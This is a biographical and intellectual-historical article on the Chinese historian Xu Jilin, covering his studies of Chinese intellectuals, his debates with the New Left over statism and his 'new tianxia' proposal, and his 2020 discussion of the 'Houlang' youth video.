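# Xu Jilin, historian of Chinese intellectuals: his work, his public debates and his views on artificial intelligence

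## Education and the study of Chinese intellectuals, 1957 to 2000

Xu Jilin (许纪霖, born 1957) is a Chinese historian at East China Normal University in Shanghai. He studies the scholars, editors and writers who have argued since the last years of the empire about what kind of country China should become. He also takes part in that argument as a public intellectual, meaning a scholar or writer who addresses the general public on questions of common concern beyond their own specialism.

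In his *Editor's and Translator's Introduction* to a 2018 volume of Xu's essays in English, the historian David Ownby describes Xu as one of China's best-known liberals but not a dissident. Xu works inside the university system and makes arguments that an author there can defend openly. About 650,000 people followed his blog before the authorities tightened their control of blogging. Ownby attributes this popularity to an elegant style and a gift for connecting history with present concerns. He recommends the essays to foreigners as an insider's record of debates that continue under an authoritarian government. The essays criticise the cult of the state, a subject Xu took up only after two decades of work on the history of intellectuals.

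### School, countryside, university

Xu is from Shanghai and finished high school in 1975, near the end of the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that Mao Zedong began in 1966. The government had suspended the university entrance examination and sent him to work in the countryside, according to the biographical note in Sinification's *Xu Jilin on Sexuality, Boredom and Political Apathy Among China’s Youth*, a 2025 translation of an interview. After the government restored the examination, he won a place at East China Normal University. He entered in 1978, received his bachelor's degree in 1982 and began to teach there.

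He spent part of his career at a different university, Shanghai Normal, and signed an essay as professor of history there in December 1998. By 2005 he was signing as a professor at East China Normal again. His long stays abroad began in 2000, with visits to the Australian National University and the National University of Singapore. He was at the Harvard-Yenching Institute from August 2001 to February 2002, according to its *XU Jilin* page, and held posts in Vancouver, Tokyo, Taipei, Paris and Aichi between 2004 and 2010. As of 2025 he was a professor at East China Normal and deputy director of its Institute of Modern Chinese Thought and Culture. Ownby notes that his command of foreign languages is limited, so he reads Western thinkers mostly in Chinese translation. He could do this because translators of his generation had made much Western scholarship available.

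### Whom he studies, and how

In a lecture in Japan in July 2010, published as *中国知识分子论* (2011) ("On Chinese intellectuals"), Xu divided people in China who work with ideas into three fields. People in the "theory world" serve the official ideology, in places such as the Central Party School. People in the "academic world" do research within a university discipline. The "world of thought" has no official standing, and its members take up large political and social questions in journals of their own, above all *Dushu* ("Reading"), a Beijing monthly founded in 1979. Xu had argued earlier that an intellectual fully becomes one only in this last field, as neither a spokesman for the state nor an expert confined to a speciality. He described the field using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of a public sphere, but added that citizens in Eastern Europe had built such a space against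 the state, whereas in China it grew out of the state's own institutions and never fully separated from them.

Xu sorts modern intellectuals into six generations, three from before the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 and three from after it. The first three are the late Qing generation, at the end of the empire; the May Fourth generation, named after the protests of 1919 and the attack on Confucian tradition that surrounded them; and a post-May Fourth generation. The later three are the generation of the "seventeen years" from 1949 to 1966, the Red Guard generation of the Cultural Revolution, and the one that followed. By 2010 he thought two more had appeared, among them people born after 1980. The writer Lu Xun and the philosopher Li Zehou had drawn up similar schemes before him. Xu groups people by the political events they lived through, so opponents can belong to the same generation.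 His scheme is less useful for people who change their minds late in life, such as the subject of his best-known portrait.

### The case of Wang Yuanhua

Much of Xu's historical writing is biography. One of his early books follows the educator Huang Yanpei and the constitutional thinker Zhang Junmai. In 2008 he wrote a long essay, *I am a Child of the Nineteenth Century*, about the literary scholar Wang Yuanhua, who had just died at the age of 87 or 88. Wang was a Communist who revised his beliefs twice.

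Wang joined the Party in occupied Shanghai in 1938, at eighteen. In 1955 he fell victim to the campaign against Hu Feng, a critic who had called Mao's theory of literature too narrow, and he spent two years in isolation under investigation. He read Hegel during that time and concluded that dogmatism comes from stopping at abstract generalisation. He thought this stage was necessary, but that a person who goes no further sees only the class to which people belong and misses their common humanity and their differences. The Party did not clear his name until 1981.

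Wang revised his views a second time in the early 1990s. As late as 1988 he had defended the May Fourth movement against its critics. Then Xu passed on a request for Wang to write a foreword to the works of Du Yaquan, an editor whom the May Fourth radicals had ridiculed for trying to reconcile Chinese and Western culture. Wang spent the summer of 1993 reading Du and decided that Du had already faced the problems of the present. He found four faults in the Enlightenment he had grown up with: a crude belief in evolution, radicalism, the treatment of ideas as mere instruments, and an ethics that shifted with the situation. He wrote that reason had brought people out of the dark ages, but that those who believed it gave them the final truth could brand everyone else a heretic.

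Xu uses Wang's life to explain what an intellectual owes, and to whom. Wang remained a Party member until he died, and its flag covered his body at the funeral, but by then he had given up easy political beliefs and saw himself as an intellectual first. On this view, loyalty to the state does not include giving up one's own judgement. On scholarship, Xu places Wang between two famous contemporaries, Ji Xianlin, who stood for learning for its own sake, and Li Shenzhi, who stood for moral and political engagement. Wang wanted "scholarly thought and thoughtful scholarship", because research without ideas becomes mere technique and ideas without research become slogans. He owed the public an independent voice. He refused to join any faction, and he befriended Lin Yusheng and Yu Yingshi, two historians in America who had attacked his 1988 essay.

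This is an obituary by a friend, built on letters and visits, and the virtues Xu picks out are the ones he recommends to everybody. It reveals more about Xu's ideal than about Wang, although Xu does mention Wang's temper and calls his rethinking in the 1980s incomplete. Although it is a eulogy, Cheek, Ownby and Fogel included it in their anthology of Chinese political argument, *Thinking China in the Age of Xi Jinping*, because elegy is one of the forms open to people who write under Party supervision. In his English introduction to the essay, Ownby adds that Wang came to liberal views more through suffering and the humanism of the Chinese classics than through Western liberal theory. Wang doubted that institutions were enough and thought that even a democracy could go bad without a humanistic spirit and public morality.

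### The Enlightenment of the 1980s

Wang's change of mind was part of a larger story, which Xu told in *啟蒙的命運* (1998), an essay in *Twenty-First Century*, a Hong Kong journal on whose editorial board he sits. Geremie Barmé and Gloria Davies translated the essay in 2000 as *The Fate of an Enlightenment*. In Chinese debate, enlightenment (启蒙, *qimeng*) means the effort, begun around May Fourth and revived in the 1980s, to spread reason, individual freedom and modern values.

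Xu begins his account inside the Communist Party. In 1978 reformers around the leadership declared practice the only test of truth and so freed themselves from Mao's doctrines. Xu compares this to Luther's Reformation, since the reformers attacked dogma by going back to the founding texts. A bolder group, including Wang Yuanhua, used the young Marx's theory of alienation to explain how a socialist society could turn against its own people. Their influence peaked in March 1983, when the veteran cultural official Zhou Yang gave a speech for the centenary of Marx's death. But their positions within the system made them easy targets when the leadership began its campaign against "spiritual pollution". They had also based their arguments on a return to Marx, so they could go no further without abandoning him.

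Younger scholars outside the power structure took that step, and Xu dates what he calls the New Enlightenment from 1984. They avoided the dangerous subject of political reform and talked about culture. Three groups led the way:

- "Toward the Future", a book series edited by Jin Guantao, promoted science and scientific method.
- "Culture: China and the World", under Gan Yang, translated European philosophy from phenomenology to the Frankfurt School.
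- The Academy of Chinese Culture, founded by scholars at Peking University, treated Chinese tradition with respect and looked for ways to join it to modern life.

Xu argues that they were united by a shared attitude. He calls this "unity of attitude", a phrase the scholar Wang Hui had coined for May Fourth. They all wanted to modernise on the model of the West, which they understood as a single package of market economy, democracy and individualism. Hardly anyone noticed that the Western thinkers they were importing disagreed with one another. Faith in a single scientific truth had drawn readers to Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, whose work undermined that faith, and the European philosophers on Gan Yang's list had grave doubts about a society run on technical reason. The arguments of the next decade were therefore present in the movement from the beginning.

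### The break-up

In 1989 the army crushed the student demonstrations in Beijing, and the New Enlightenment stopped. Xu maintains that its members would eventually have begun to question themselves even without that shock. He counts three splits in the following decade.

The first was between "thought" and "learning". Some scholars criticised the shallow excitement of the 1980s and returned to careful research, while others accused them of deserting the public. Xu sides with neither, and argues that some of those who returned to research were pursuing enlightenment by other means. His friend Liu Qing, a political theorist, went further. He considered the division between thought and learning false and blamed it for both empty professionalism and factional quarrels, according to the summary in *編後語*, the editors' afterword to the April 2005 issue of *Twenty-First Century*.

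The market caused the second split. Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, restarted economic reform in 1992, and intellectuals who had called for a market economy were among the first to suffer from it. A joke at the time was that people who built atomic bombs earned less than people who sold tea eggs. In 1994 a group in Shanghai that included Xu published a series of dialogues in *Dushu* lamenting the loss of the "humanistic spirit". The novelist Wang Meng, a former minister of culture, replied that China had never had such a spirit to lose, and asked whether the group wanted to go back to the days before reform.

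The third split, between liberals and the New Left, proved the deepest. Liberals in China want individual freedoms, the rule of law and constitutional limits on power. The liberal philosopher Xu Youyu explained their return in *自由主义与当代中国* (1999) ("Liberalism and contemporary China"). He argued that with the market officially accepted and political reform back on the agenda, only liberalism offered a suitable language for discussing citizens' rights and the division of power. In 1997 two translations of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek became bestsellers. At the end of that year Wang Hui published the essay known in English as *Contemporary Chinese Thought and the Question of Modernity*, in which he accused the Enlightenment thinkers of the 1980s of supplying the ideology for a capitalist society. The New Left, whose leading figures had often studied in the West, gives priority to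 equality and social justice, is more accepting of the revolutionary past than liberals are, and rejects global capitalism.

Both sides saw officials and businessmen growing rich on state property while ordinary people lost out, but they disagreed about the cause. Hayek's followers blamed political power, which had never left the market, and called for more complete markets and constitutional protection for private property. The New Left thought the talk of free markets was a cover for the theft, and wanted the state to intervene and ordinary people to have a say in running the economy. Xu was looking for a "third way" between them, along the lines of the American philosopher John Rawls, in which liberty came first and the state then shifted resources towards the weak.

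Xu's list of splits leaves out a third camp, the New Confucians. Cheek and colleagues define them as thinkers who see the future of China, and ultimately of the world, in a revived Confucian order, with rule by a moral elite instead of elections. In 1998 Xu mentioned only a mild cultural conservatism, which he traced back to the Academy of Chinese Culture. The division into liberals, New Left and New Confucians later became the usual way to describe Chinese debate, but Ownby warns against relying on it because critics invented some of the labels as insults and people move between groups. Gan Yang, for example, went from the liberals to a mixture of the left and Confucianism. Xu made a similar complaint in a sequel, *啟蒙的自我瓦解* (2005) ("The self-dissolution of the Enlightenment"), where he called the division into liberals and New Left misleading and replaced it with five currents. Two were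 liberal in different ways, and a third was made up of economists who put growth before everything else.

The sequel also contains his fullest explanation of the break-up. Intellectuals now had different incomes, spoke for different classes, had read different books and wanted different kinds of modern society. Behind these differences Xu saw a point made by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that liberty, equality and progress are all good but cannot all be had in full at once. The camps were fighting over the legacy of one movement, and each still confidently prescribed a total solution for China. A reader who replied in *三邊互動*, the journal's letters column, described the break-up instead as a change of mentality. The 1980s had been an age of belief, in which people expected modernisation to give them a faith as well as a better society, and no programme of reform could have met that expectation.

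The China scholar Kagami Mitsuyuki raised a more serious objection in his comments on Xu's 2010 lecture. Kagami said that every real community contains conflicts of interest and opinion, so disagreement cannot explain why Chinese intellectuals failed to rebuild theirs. He suspected that they were afraid, knowing after 1989 that a united body of intellectuals would be strong enough to invite repression. Neither man offered evidence that would settle the question, and such evidence would be hard to find, since people who keep apart out of fear have good reason not to say so. Xu did not address the point about fear in his reply. He agreed that people with different views can form a community, provided that they accept some public reason above their interests and values. He said that Chinese intellectuals had not done this. When a dispute broke out, they asked which side a person was on, and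 old friends stopped speaking. Xu said he had given up expecting better from his contemporaries and was counting on the next generation. When a student asked how the young were supposed to escape their teachers' habits, he answered that a system can change overnight but a change of habits takes three generations.

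## Liberalism, the state and the "new tianxia", 2000 to 2018

After three decades of growth in China, and after the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis had damaged America's standing, many Chinese intellectuals began to present their country's system as a model for others. Xu shared their pride in the growth but disliked the "China chorus", his name for the many people who claimed that China had its own path to wealth and power and need not answer to anyone else's values. His main replies are in *Rethinking China's Rise* (2018), a collection of eight essays translated by Ownby, seven of which date from 2010 to 2015. Xu had written in 2005 that the Enlightenment of the 1980s had dissolved itself. In 2011 he published *How the Enlightenment was Reborn*, whose Chinese title means roughly "how the Enlightenment comes back from the dead", and *Readers Stand Up*. The China Story, an Australian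 website on Chinese affairs, counts both among his major works.

### The people and the state

In *The Specter of Leviathan* (2018), first published in Chinese in 2011, Xu defines statism as worshipping state power and subordinating everything else to the interests of the state, in this case the Party-state. He did not object to a strong state as such. He directed most of his criticism at the New Left.

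In Xu's account, several leading New Left writers who had spoken up for workers and peasants in the 1990s came to trust the state to act for the people, and so gave up the people's claims against it. Ownby cites Wang Hui, who was once wary of state power but has since argued that the Communist Party became "nationalised" over the history of the People's Republic and now fully represents the people's interests. Ownby calls this a statement of faith, since nobody could prove it. He also cites Gan Yang, who used to call for mass elections but now wants to combine the traditions of Confucius, Mao and Deng. Individual freedom has no important place in any of these traditions.

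Xu answered the political scientist Wang Shaoguang in more detail. In *Four Lectures on Democracy* (2008), Wang said that Western elections were a way of choosing masters (选主, *xuanzhu*), a play on the Chinese word for democracy (民主, *minzhu*). He argued that they gave most people no direct part in decisions and remained oligarchic. Xu thought this exaggerated but partly right. Western critics had long pointed out that money can capture elections and that voting alone weakens civic spirit, but they wanted to add deliberation and participation to competitive elections, while Wang wanted to replace them. Xu called direct rule by the people a fine ideal but asked how a country as large as China, unlike a Greek city-state, could practise it.

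Wang also offered a second definition, "responsive democracy", under which a government is democratic if its policies reflect what people need and want. This definition completes the step from the people to the state. If good policy is the only test, no one outside the government has the power to say that it has failed, whereas voters can dismiss a government that has misjudged them.

Others on the left have since reached a similar verdict. Ownby (2024), in *How China's New Left Embraced the State*, reports a conversation in Beijing the year before with a well-known socialist, who complained that China no longer had a left wing. He said the people who called themselves leftists were really on the extreme right and even flirted with fascism.

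Xu explains the change mainly through ideas, and Sang He (2020), in *中國特色國家主義* ("Statism with Chinese characteristics"), credits him with one of the few systematic accounts of it. Sang also reports two explanations based on interests. Zheng Ziyan attributes the left's conversion to the growth of state capital. Gao Chaoqun sees an alliance between state monopolies and part of the bureaucracy, which won public support by joining forces with left-wing critics of the market. These accounts explain better than Xu's why statism gained powerful supporters when it did, but they explain less well why gifted people believed in it.

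### The German precedent

For Xu, statism rests on historicism, the view that values belong to each nation's history and that there are no universal values by which to judge them. He traces historicism to Germany in the early nineteenth century. Napoleon's armies had arrived in the name of a universal French civilisation, and German intellectuals replied that nothing was universal, that there was only history, and that each nation's history was embodied in its state. Thinkers in Japan, India, Turkey and China later responded to foreign pressure with the same argument.

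The comparison with Germany and Japan is about where such a reply can lead. If people are members of a nation first and individuals second, they find their meaning in the state, and the state can require this of them. If ceremonies and propaganda fail to keep them loyal, it can look for enemies at home or abroad. In the end, no values remain that anyone could use to restrain it. Ownby notes that Xu never says outright that China is heading toward fascism. But Xu did write in 2015 that East Asia resembled Europe in the first half of the twentieth century, when national interest came before everything and two world wars followed. China had its own precedent in the 1930s, when Jiang Tingfu, Ding Wenjiang and other scholars with liberal reputations called for a dictatorship strong enough to meet the Japanese threat and build up industry.

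Xu thinks the direction of Chinese thought could change again. He describes modern Chinese thought as swinging between "civilisational consciousness", which is open to the world, and "cultural consciousness", which protects what is native. The late Qing reformer Liang Qichao welcomed Western values, then recoiled from them after the First World War, just as a younger generation was taking them up. Chinese thought was open in the 1980s and has been defensive since the 1990s.

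### Why China should offer shared values

Xu's argument against historicism depends on a distinction between culture, which concerns what is ours, and civilisation, which concerns what is good, for other people as well as for us. A person who defends a practice by saying that it is Chinese has not shown that it is good.

Xu then argues that the historicists' patriotism rests on a Western idea. Confucianism, he says, never claimed to be good only for the Chinese. The idea that each nation has its own values came to China from Europe, along with the nation-state. Those who boast of China's uniqueness are therefore proud of succeeding on Western terms. In Xu's view, China did very well at the technical side of what it learned from Europe, the pursuit of wealth and strength, but failed at freedom, the rule of law and democracy.

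Xu's last argument about power is that national interest can persuade only those who stand to gain from it. When the foreign ministry answers criticism by saying that a matter is internal and foreigners may not meddle, it gives them no reason to agree. A country that wants the influence of a great civilisation has to convince outsiders with values they can hold too. Modern civilisation began in western Europe, but it changed as it spread through East Asia, India and Latin America, and Xu thinks it now belongs to everyone. China could put forward its own version instead of copying the West, and defend it with arguments.

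Xu scorned the Chinese fashion for two German-born thinkers, Carl Schmitt, a jurist who served the Nazis, and Leo Strauss, a critic of modern liberal thought who made his career in America. Jiang Shigong, a law professor at Peking University, drew on such sources to argue that the Communist Party has an "unwritten constitution" that reaches beyond the written one. Xu observed that the people making these arguments worked at the best universities and were not old-fashioned Marxists. Many had studied in the West, and they supported their claims with "faddish Western theories". He found it absurd to use Schmitt, a Western thinker, to prove that China was unique.

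This shows an inconsistency in anyone who rejects Western learning on principle, but it does not refute Schmitt, because foreign ideas can be correct. Yang Tao, a reader in Hubei, gave a more sympathetic explanation of Schmitt's appeal, writing to *Twenty-First Century* in 2006 that Chinese intellectuals had turned to him because social conflict in the country was getting worse. Yang added that some on the right were reading him too.

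Jiang later set out the opposing view of universal civilisation in *文明终结与世界帝国* (2022) ("The end of civilisation and world empire"). He argued that the modern "universal civilisation" is a society of desire, which destroyed the moral order of the classical civilisations and helped to create a world empire built by America. He concluded that China's rise must revive Chinese civilisation. The literary scholar Zhang Xudong has also criticised Western claims to universality on historical grounds, and thinks that globalisation no longer looks innocent because of markets, geopolitics and inequality. Neither was replying to Xu by name. Xu's 2015 essay offers a kind of answer, since he agrees that no single civilisation may set the standard and looks for values that many civilisations already share.

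### What Xu keeps of tianxia, and what he drops

Tianxia (天下), literally "all under heaven", is the traditional Chinese idea of a civilised order wider than any one state. Xu first wrote of a "new tianxia" in 2012 and gave his fullest account of it in a 2015 essay, translated as *The New Tianxia* (2018).

Xu keeps the idea of a standard above the state. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu distinguished the loss of a state, which is only the fall of a dynasty, from the loss of tianxia, after which people devour one another. Xu also keeps the openness he finds in the old order. He argues that the line between Chinese and barbarians depended on civilisation, and that people crossed it in both directions. The Han Chinese adopted both Buddhism and the habit of sitting on chairs from outside.

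Xu drops the centre and the hierarchy of the old tianxia. It had three circles: the lands the emperor ruled through his officials, the borderlands he ruled through local chiefs, and the foreign countries that sent tribute. Xu admits that the empire spread by "violence, subjugation, and enslavement" as well as by its culture, and he calls any plan to restore it reactionary. He also drops the mandate of heaven, which had justified the emperor's claim to rule the world. He replaces these with the equality of sovereign states, limited by values that different civilisations can all recognise.

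For these values Xu borrows the term "overlapping consensus" from John Rawls, the philosopher behind his earlier "third way", but he disagrees with Rawls about where it applies. Rawls thought that citizens of different faiths could base a just constitution on the points where their beliefs overlap, and that human rights could govern relations between peoples. Xu argues that a country needs a thicker set of common values than an overlap can supply, but that Western human rights standards are too demanding between civilisations, where only a minimal ethics will work. This position is awkward for a liberal, because Xu does not list what the minimum contains, and a government could accept a very thin one without changing how it treats anybody.

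### Tibet, Xinjiang and the seas

Xu once raised political legitimacy with Wang Hui, during a discussion at Fudan University of Wang's history of Chinese thought. Wang replied that it was closely tied to whether to understand China as an empire or as a nation-state. Xu gave his own answer in 2015, arguing that China governs an empire with the methods of a nation-state. In his view, it tries to make one uniform people out of many, and since the Han are more than nine-tenths of the population, uniformity in practice means becoming like the Han.

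He thinks the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) managed better. Its Manchu rulers governed the Han provinces through Confucian institutions and used Tibetan Buddhism as a bond with the Mongols and Tibetans. The same ruler was emperor to the Han, Great Khan to the Mongols and a living bodhisattva to the Tibetans. Xu wants loyalty to a constitution to replace loyalty to the monarch. All citizens would have equal rights, and minorities would also have collective rights to protect their religions and languages. He would extend "one country, two systems", Deng's formula for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, to the autonomous border regions. He thinks current policy is too lenient with minorities in applying the law, which the Han who live among them resent, and too uniform in matters of religion, culture and self-government.

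Xu disagrees with those Chinese liberals who hold that democracy and federalism would settle all this at once. He points to the Ottoman and Soviet empires, which broke up when their central governments weakened. But his own plan also needs a constitution that the central government obeys, and he does not explain how China would get one.

In foreign policy, he proposes treating the disputed waters of East Asia as a commons. He borrows the Japanese historian Hamashita Takeshi's idea that seafarers in the region once shared the sea, and that Europeans introduced the habit of dividing it like land. Xu sees this older tradition in Deng's suggestion in the 1980s that China and Japan set aside their quarrel over the Diaoyu or Senkaku islands and develop the area together. If the seas had no sovereign borders in the past, China's historical claims to them fail along with everyone else's, although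 Xu does not draw that conclusion.

He would like an East Asian community to follow, based on more than trade. He argues that European integration rested on Christianity and the Enlightenment, whereas only interests have united or divided the countries of East Asia since the end of the Cold War. These countries do share a past in Buddhism, Confucianism and Chinese characters. Xu places more hope in contacts between intellectuals and ordinary people than in treaties between governments. Ownby, Xu's translator, says he does not know whether Xu means the proposals seriously or as a provocation.

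### Zhao Tingyang's tianxia

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who published a book on the "tianxia system" in 2005, has the best-known theory of tianxia. In his later book *All under Heaven*, Zhao insists that the word refers to the world and never to a state. His model is the Zhou dynasty's system, which ended in 221 BCE, when the first emperor unified China. Chu (2020), in *Whither Chinese IR?*, explains that Zhao ranks order as the highest political virtue and wants a single institution for the whole world, modelled on the traditional family.

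Xu wants no such institution and finds the idea of one uniform world state terrifying. He would leave sovereignty with the nations, which would work out their common values by talking. He and Zhao also use history differently. Zhao's historical model ended before the empire began, so he can treat the conquests of later dynasties as irrelevant. Xu takes his lessons in government from the Qing, who were conquerors, so he has to separate their tolerance from the force that made it possible. According to Chu, Zhao has played down or denied the ethnocentrism of ancient China, while Xu concedes it and tries to remove it.

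### Does China stay at the centre?

Many critics suspect that any theory of tianxia will end up placing China above other countries. The Korean historian Baik Youngseo raised this concern with Chinese readers before Xu's essay appeared. He wrote that China's old empire never broke up into nation-states, so its imperial character may grow stronger as the country does. He also wrote that China's neighbours will not willingly follow its lead unless it becomes democratic.

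Xu quotes Baik at length and agrees that the fear has grounds, but argues that democracy would not remove it. China is so large that Korea and Vietnam would be nervous even of a Chinese "empire of freedom", so peace in the region needs separate work that cannot wait for political reform in Beijing. He even allows that a China without democracy could help to build that peace, provided it had the rule of law at home and respected international rules. The point about size is persuasive, but it does not address Baik's other concern, about who defines universal values. In a later response, which Chu quotes, Baik said that universal values would be visible only to someone who thought from the periphery, in places such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and the minority regions.

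Chu develops this into the most thorough criticism of the new tianxia, focusing on Xu's version because Xu had tried hardest to avoid putting China first. Chu points out that the Tang court's marriage alliance with Tibet, which Chinese writers often cite as proof of goodwill, followed heavy defeats by Tibetan armies, and that the Mongols and Manchus won China through decades of war. Chu also doubts that the proposal is new, since international institutions already exist to promote dialogue between nations. Chu's deepest objection is that Xu makes tianxia Chinese and nationalism Western, then offers the first as a cure for the second, so China appears as the one civilisation able to rescue the rest. Even Xu's promise that China will not dominate assumes that it could, since nobody expects such a promise from Vietnam.

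Xu's essay contains evidence for this. He calls China a nation that bears Hegel's "world spirit", and says that the old empire "did not need enemies", which is hard to reconcile with the violence he admits elsewhere. But Chu draws too sharp a contrast between China and the West, because Xu's values are less Chinese than his vocabulary suggests. Xu counts freedom, the rule of law and democracy among Europe's contributions, praises Europeans for moving beyond the nation-state after 1945, and faults China for learning the wrong things from Europe.

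Reading the China Dream, Ownby's translation website, contrasts Xu's attempt to reclaim the tradition for liberal ends with *If Horses had Wings*, the historian Ge Zhaoguang's direct attack on the New Confucians of mainland China. Ge's approach avoids the trap that Chu describes. But a liberal may still want to use the vocabulary of tianxia, as Xu does, because it has a better chance of reaching readers who already care about tianxia and would not read a book on Rawls.

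### A liberal inside the system

Xu wants a constitution that limits the state and a society strong enough to manage many of its own affairs. In May 2012 he wrote in the magazine *China Reforms* in favour of "small government, big society", a slogan then current in the southern province of Guangdong. As The China Story recounts, he praised the province's handling of protests in the village of Wukan. He also implied that harsh policing did not work, but did not name the rival city of Chongqing, where the Party chief Bo Xilai had used it in a campaign against organised crime.

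Xu disagrees with many liberals about what holds a society together. In a 2006 article on two Republican-era liberals, he contrasted Zhang Foquan, who based the nation on political principles, with Zhang Junmai, who based it on a common culture. The new tianxia draws on both, with a constitution for all citizens and Confucianism as the cultural identity of the Han. Xu also uses the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of a "great disembedding", the separation of modern individuals from the order that once gave them a place. This took centuries in Europe but a few decades in China, where the old order ran from the family through the state to tianxia. Duan Lian, reviewing Xu's 2017 book on the subject, places China's disembedding around the fall of the empire. Xu believes that people who had lost their older ties then became emotionally attached to the nation and the state.

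Xu thinks Confucianism might supply some of what is missing, as a "civil religion" of shared manners and moral ties, comparable to the public role of Christianity and Judaism in America. He opposes making it a state religion and accuses the New Confucians who want to do so of seeking power. Here too he is trying to bridge the camps, conceding to the left that elections have faults and to the conservatives that a free society needs a moral consensus. This makes his own position somewhat less clear. He has told Ownby privately more than once that he no longer considers himself a liberal.

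Ownby calls Xu an establishment intellectual because of how he seeks influence, and also mentions a milder label, William Callahan's "citizen intellectual". The Party-state controls much of what intellectual life depends on, including universities and publishing, and writers like Xu address the Party-state, their colleagues and the public at once. Dissidents such as the artist Ai Weiwei and the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo gave up that position or lost it. Xu could attack the worship of the state in print, but censorship obliged him to leave the dissidents out of his accounts of Chinese thought.

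## Young people and traditional culture, 2018 to 2021

Under Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in 2012, arguments of this kind became harder to publish. Xu wrote less about the state and more about young people, Chinese tradition and identity politics in the United States. Ownby sees this as a tactic. In his introduction to *Getting a Hold on Tradition Requires Building Cultural Consciousness* (2021), a translated interview with Xu, he writes that liberals adapted "not by going silent, but by changing the subject". In *Si los intelectuales chinos no pueden criticar al gobierno, entonces... ¿de qué hablan?* (2023), he lists inequality, schools, the housing market and even China's support for Russia in Ukraine as subjects that intellectuals can still discuss, as long as they do not directly criticise Xi or the Party-state.

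Ownby had examined this kind of change more closely in another liberal, the political theorist Ren Jiantao. For *What Has Xi Jinping Wrought?* he compared twelve of Ren's texts from 2012 with eleven from 2020. In 2012 Ren was demanding property rights and predicting economic collapse. By 2020 he had almost dropped both themes and was writing mainly about artificial intelligence and government. Ownby could not tell whether Ren was censoring himself, had found new interests, or both.

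It is also hard to tell whether Xu turned to young people and traditional culture because of pressure on public debate. He was already sorting intellectuals into generations by 2010, and he taught students born in every decade from the 1960s to the 2000s. He said he turned to tradition because the more he studied modern Chinese thought, the more of the old culture he found in it. Ownby suspects that Xu was also influenced by the weekend seminars he gave to entrepreneurs who wanted to hear about traditional culture, and by a book he admired in which the historian Hsu Cho-yun offered this culture as a remedy for modern ills. Still, Ownby reports in his introduction to *Exclusive Interview with Xu Jilin* (2025) that Xu, looking back, thought the space for public debate had begun to close around 2010.

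In 2021 Xu gave another reason, saying that young people would not follow his generation even if the controls disappeared. If he was right, liberals had good cause to study the young regardless of what the censors allowed.

### A tribute that misfired

On 3 May 2020, the eve of China's Youth Day, the video platform Bilibili released a film of just under four minutes called "Houlang" (后浪). The title means "rear waves" and comes from a saying that each new generation pushes on the one before it, like waves on the Yangzi. In the film, He Bing, a well-known actor aged 52, told young people how much he admired and envied them. "You have what we didn't have — that is, the right to choose," he said, over pictures of them travelling, playing esports and dressing up as cartoon characters.

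The film had official backing. Six mainstream media outlets released it jointly with Bilibili, and state television showed it just before the main evening news, according to CGTN's *Bilibili's May 4th Youth Day video sparks discussion on social media* (2020). CGTN, a state broadcaster, reported that the film had resonated with many young people.

By 7 May a related hashtag had received more than 500 million views, and Sixth Tone's *Viral Youth Day Video Gets Lukewarm Reception Among Young Chinese* (2020) found opinion divided. Yu Wenle, a 25-year-old teacher in Xiamen, recorded a rebuttal, objecting that the film made society look like a paradise and left out the pressure his generation faced at work and in the job market. A 32-year-old designer compared it to parents talking about the good children in the neighbourhood. Fang Kecheng, who teaches journalism in Hong Kong, called it an advertisement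 aimed at investors and kept acceptable to the authorities, and said it showed nothing of young people's ability to criticise and rebel.

The film provoked real resentment, but Ownby overstated it when he later wrote that virtually everyone hated the film, since Sixth Tone also quoted enthusiastic viewers. The resentment also had causes outside the film. Global Voices, a citizen-media site, connected it with research by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which had found that people born in the 1990s were the least happy age group in the country. "Houlang" became one of the internet catchwords of the year, and people used it to mock young Chinese who could not hide their privilege.

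### The discussion of 16 July 2020

Ten weeks later Xu moderated a discussion of the film at East China Normal University. His three guests represented people born in different decades: Zhou Lian, a philosopher at Renmin University in Beijing, for the 1970s; Zhang Xiaoyu, a researcher in world politics at Xu's university, for the 1980s; and Shao Heng, a vice-president of Dedao, a Chinese counterpart of TED Talks, for the 1990s. A transcript is available in English as *Houlang and Houlang Culture*.

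One of the guests had complained beforehand that the topic was fake, so Xu began by asking whether houlang existed. Zhou doubted that the word could explain anything. He thought it would survive as a joke, and he called the film "a political show grafted onto a commercial". In his view, the older generation had flattered the young in the hope of gratitude, and the young had refused to let anyone speak for them. Zhou particularly objected to the "right to choose". It resembles what Isaiah Berlin called negative freedom, the absence of interference by others. But Zhou said that people are not really choosing if the powers that offer the choices have also shaped their desires and ideals.

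Zhang took the film more seriously as a sign of the times. He compared it with a famous 1980 letter, published under the name Pan Xiao, in which a young woman asked why life's road kept getting narrower. Earlier appeals had called on young people to save the nation or build it up, but the film defined them by what they could buy. Those who could not afford to buy an identity knew only what they were not. Zhang counted himself among them, since he could not tell who belonged to the houlang, only that he did not. He also saw the quarrel as partly moral, because the older generation had taken most of the gains from growth and the young blamed them for it.

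Shao asked where the boundary lay. Many viewers' comments on the film encouraged people about to sit the university entrance examination, so Bilibili's houlang seemed to be still at school. But researchers on youth culture had told her of people born as late as 1995 who claimed to be having a midlife crisis. She also pointed out that the generations were getting smaller, from about 230 million people born in the 1980s to 195 million born in the 1990s.

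Xu thought the film raised a real question but its answer was one-sided. In the 1990s and early 2000s, he said, Chinese intellectuals sorted one another into left and right, and could tell which side a person was on by asking which newspaper they read. In the following decade they paid more attention to the division between upper and lower classes. The film had added a third division, between younger and older, which Xu considered mainly cultural.

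His guests liked the scheme but thought he gave too much weight to its newest part. Zhou suspected that differences between young and old came largely from politics and money. Anyone could read novels online, he argued, but dressing up as cartoon characters and travelling abroad depended on what a family could afford. Shao agreed with him, and Zhang thought the talk of generations hid a break in society as a whole. Xu conceded that generational differences could "in a certain sense" be reduced to class, but said that culture was his field and interested him more.

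That explains his choice of subject but does not answer Zhou. Later research gave Zhou some support. Cheng Dexing, Wei Tiantian and Miao Maoshao (2022), who work at a Communist Youth League school in Zhejiang, analysed online comments on the film in *当代青年社会情绪的多重面向* ("The many sides of young people's social emotions today"). They found resentment of class division and relative deprivation, the feeling of having less than others like oneself. They concluded that the conflict between generations was about class as well as culture and who gets to speak. Online commenters are not a fair sample of young people, but a Youth League school has little reason to exaggerate class resentment.

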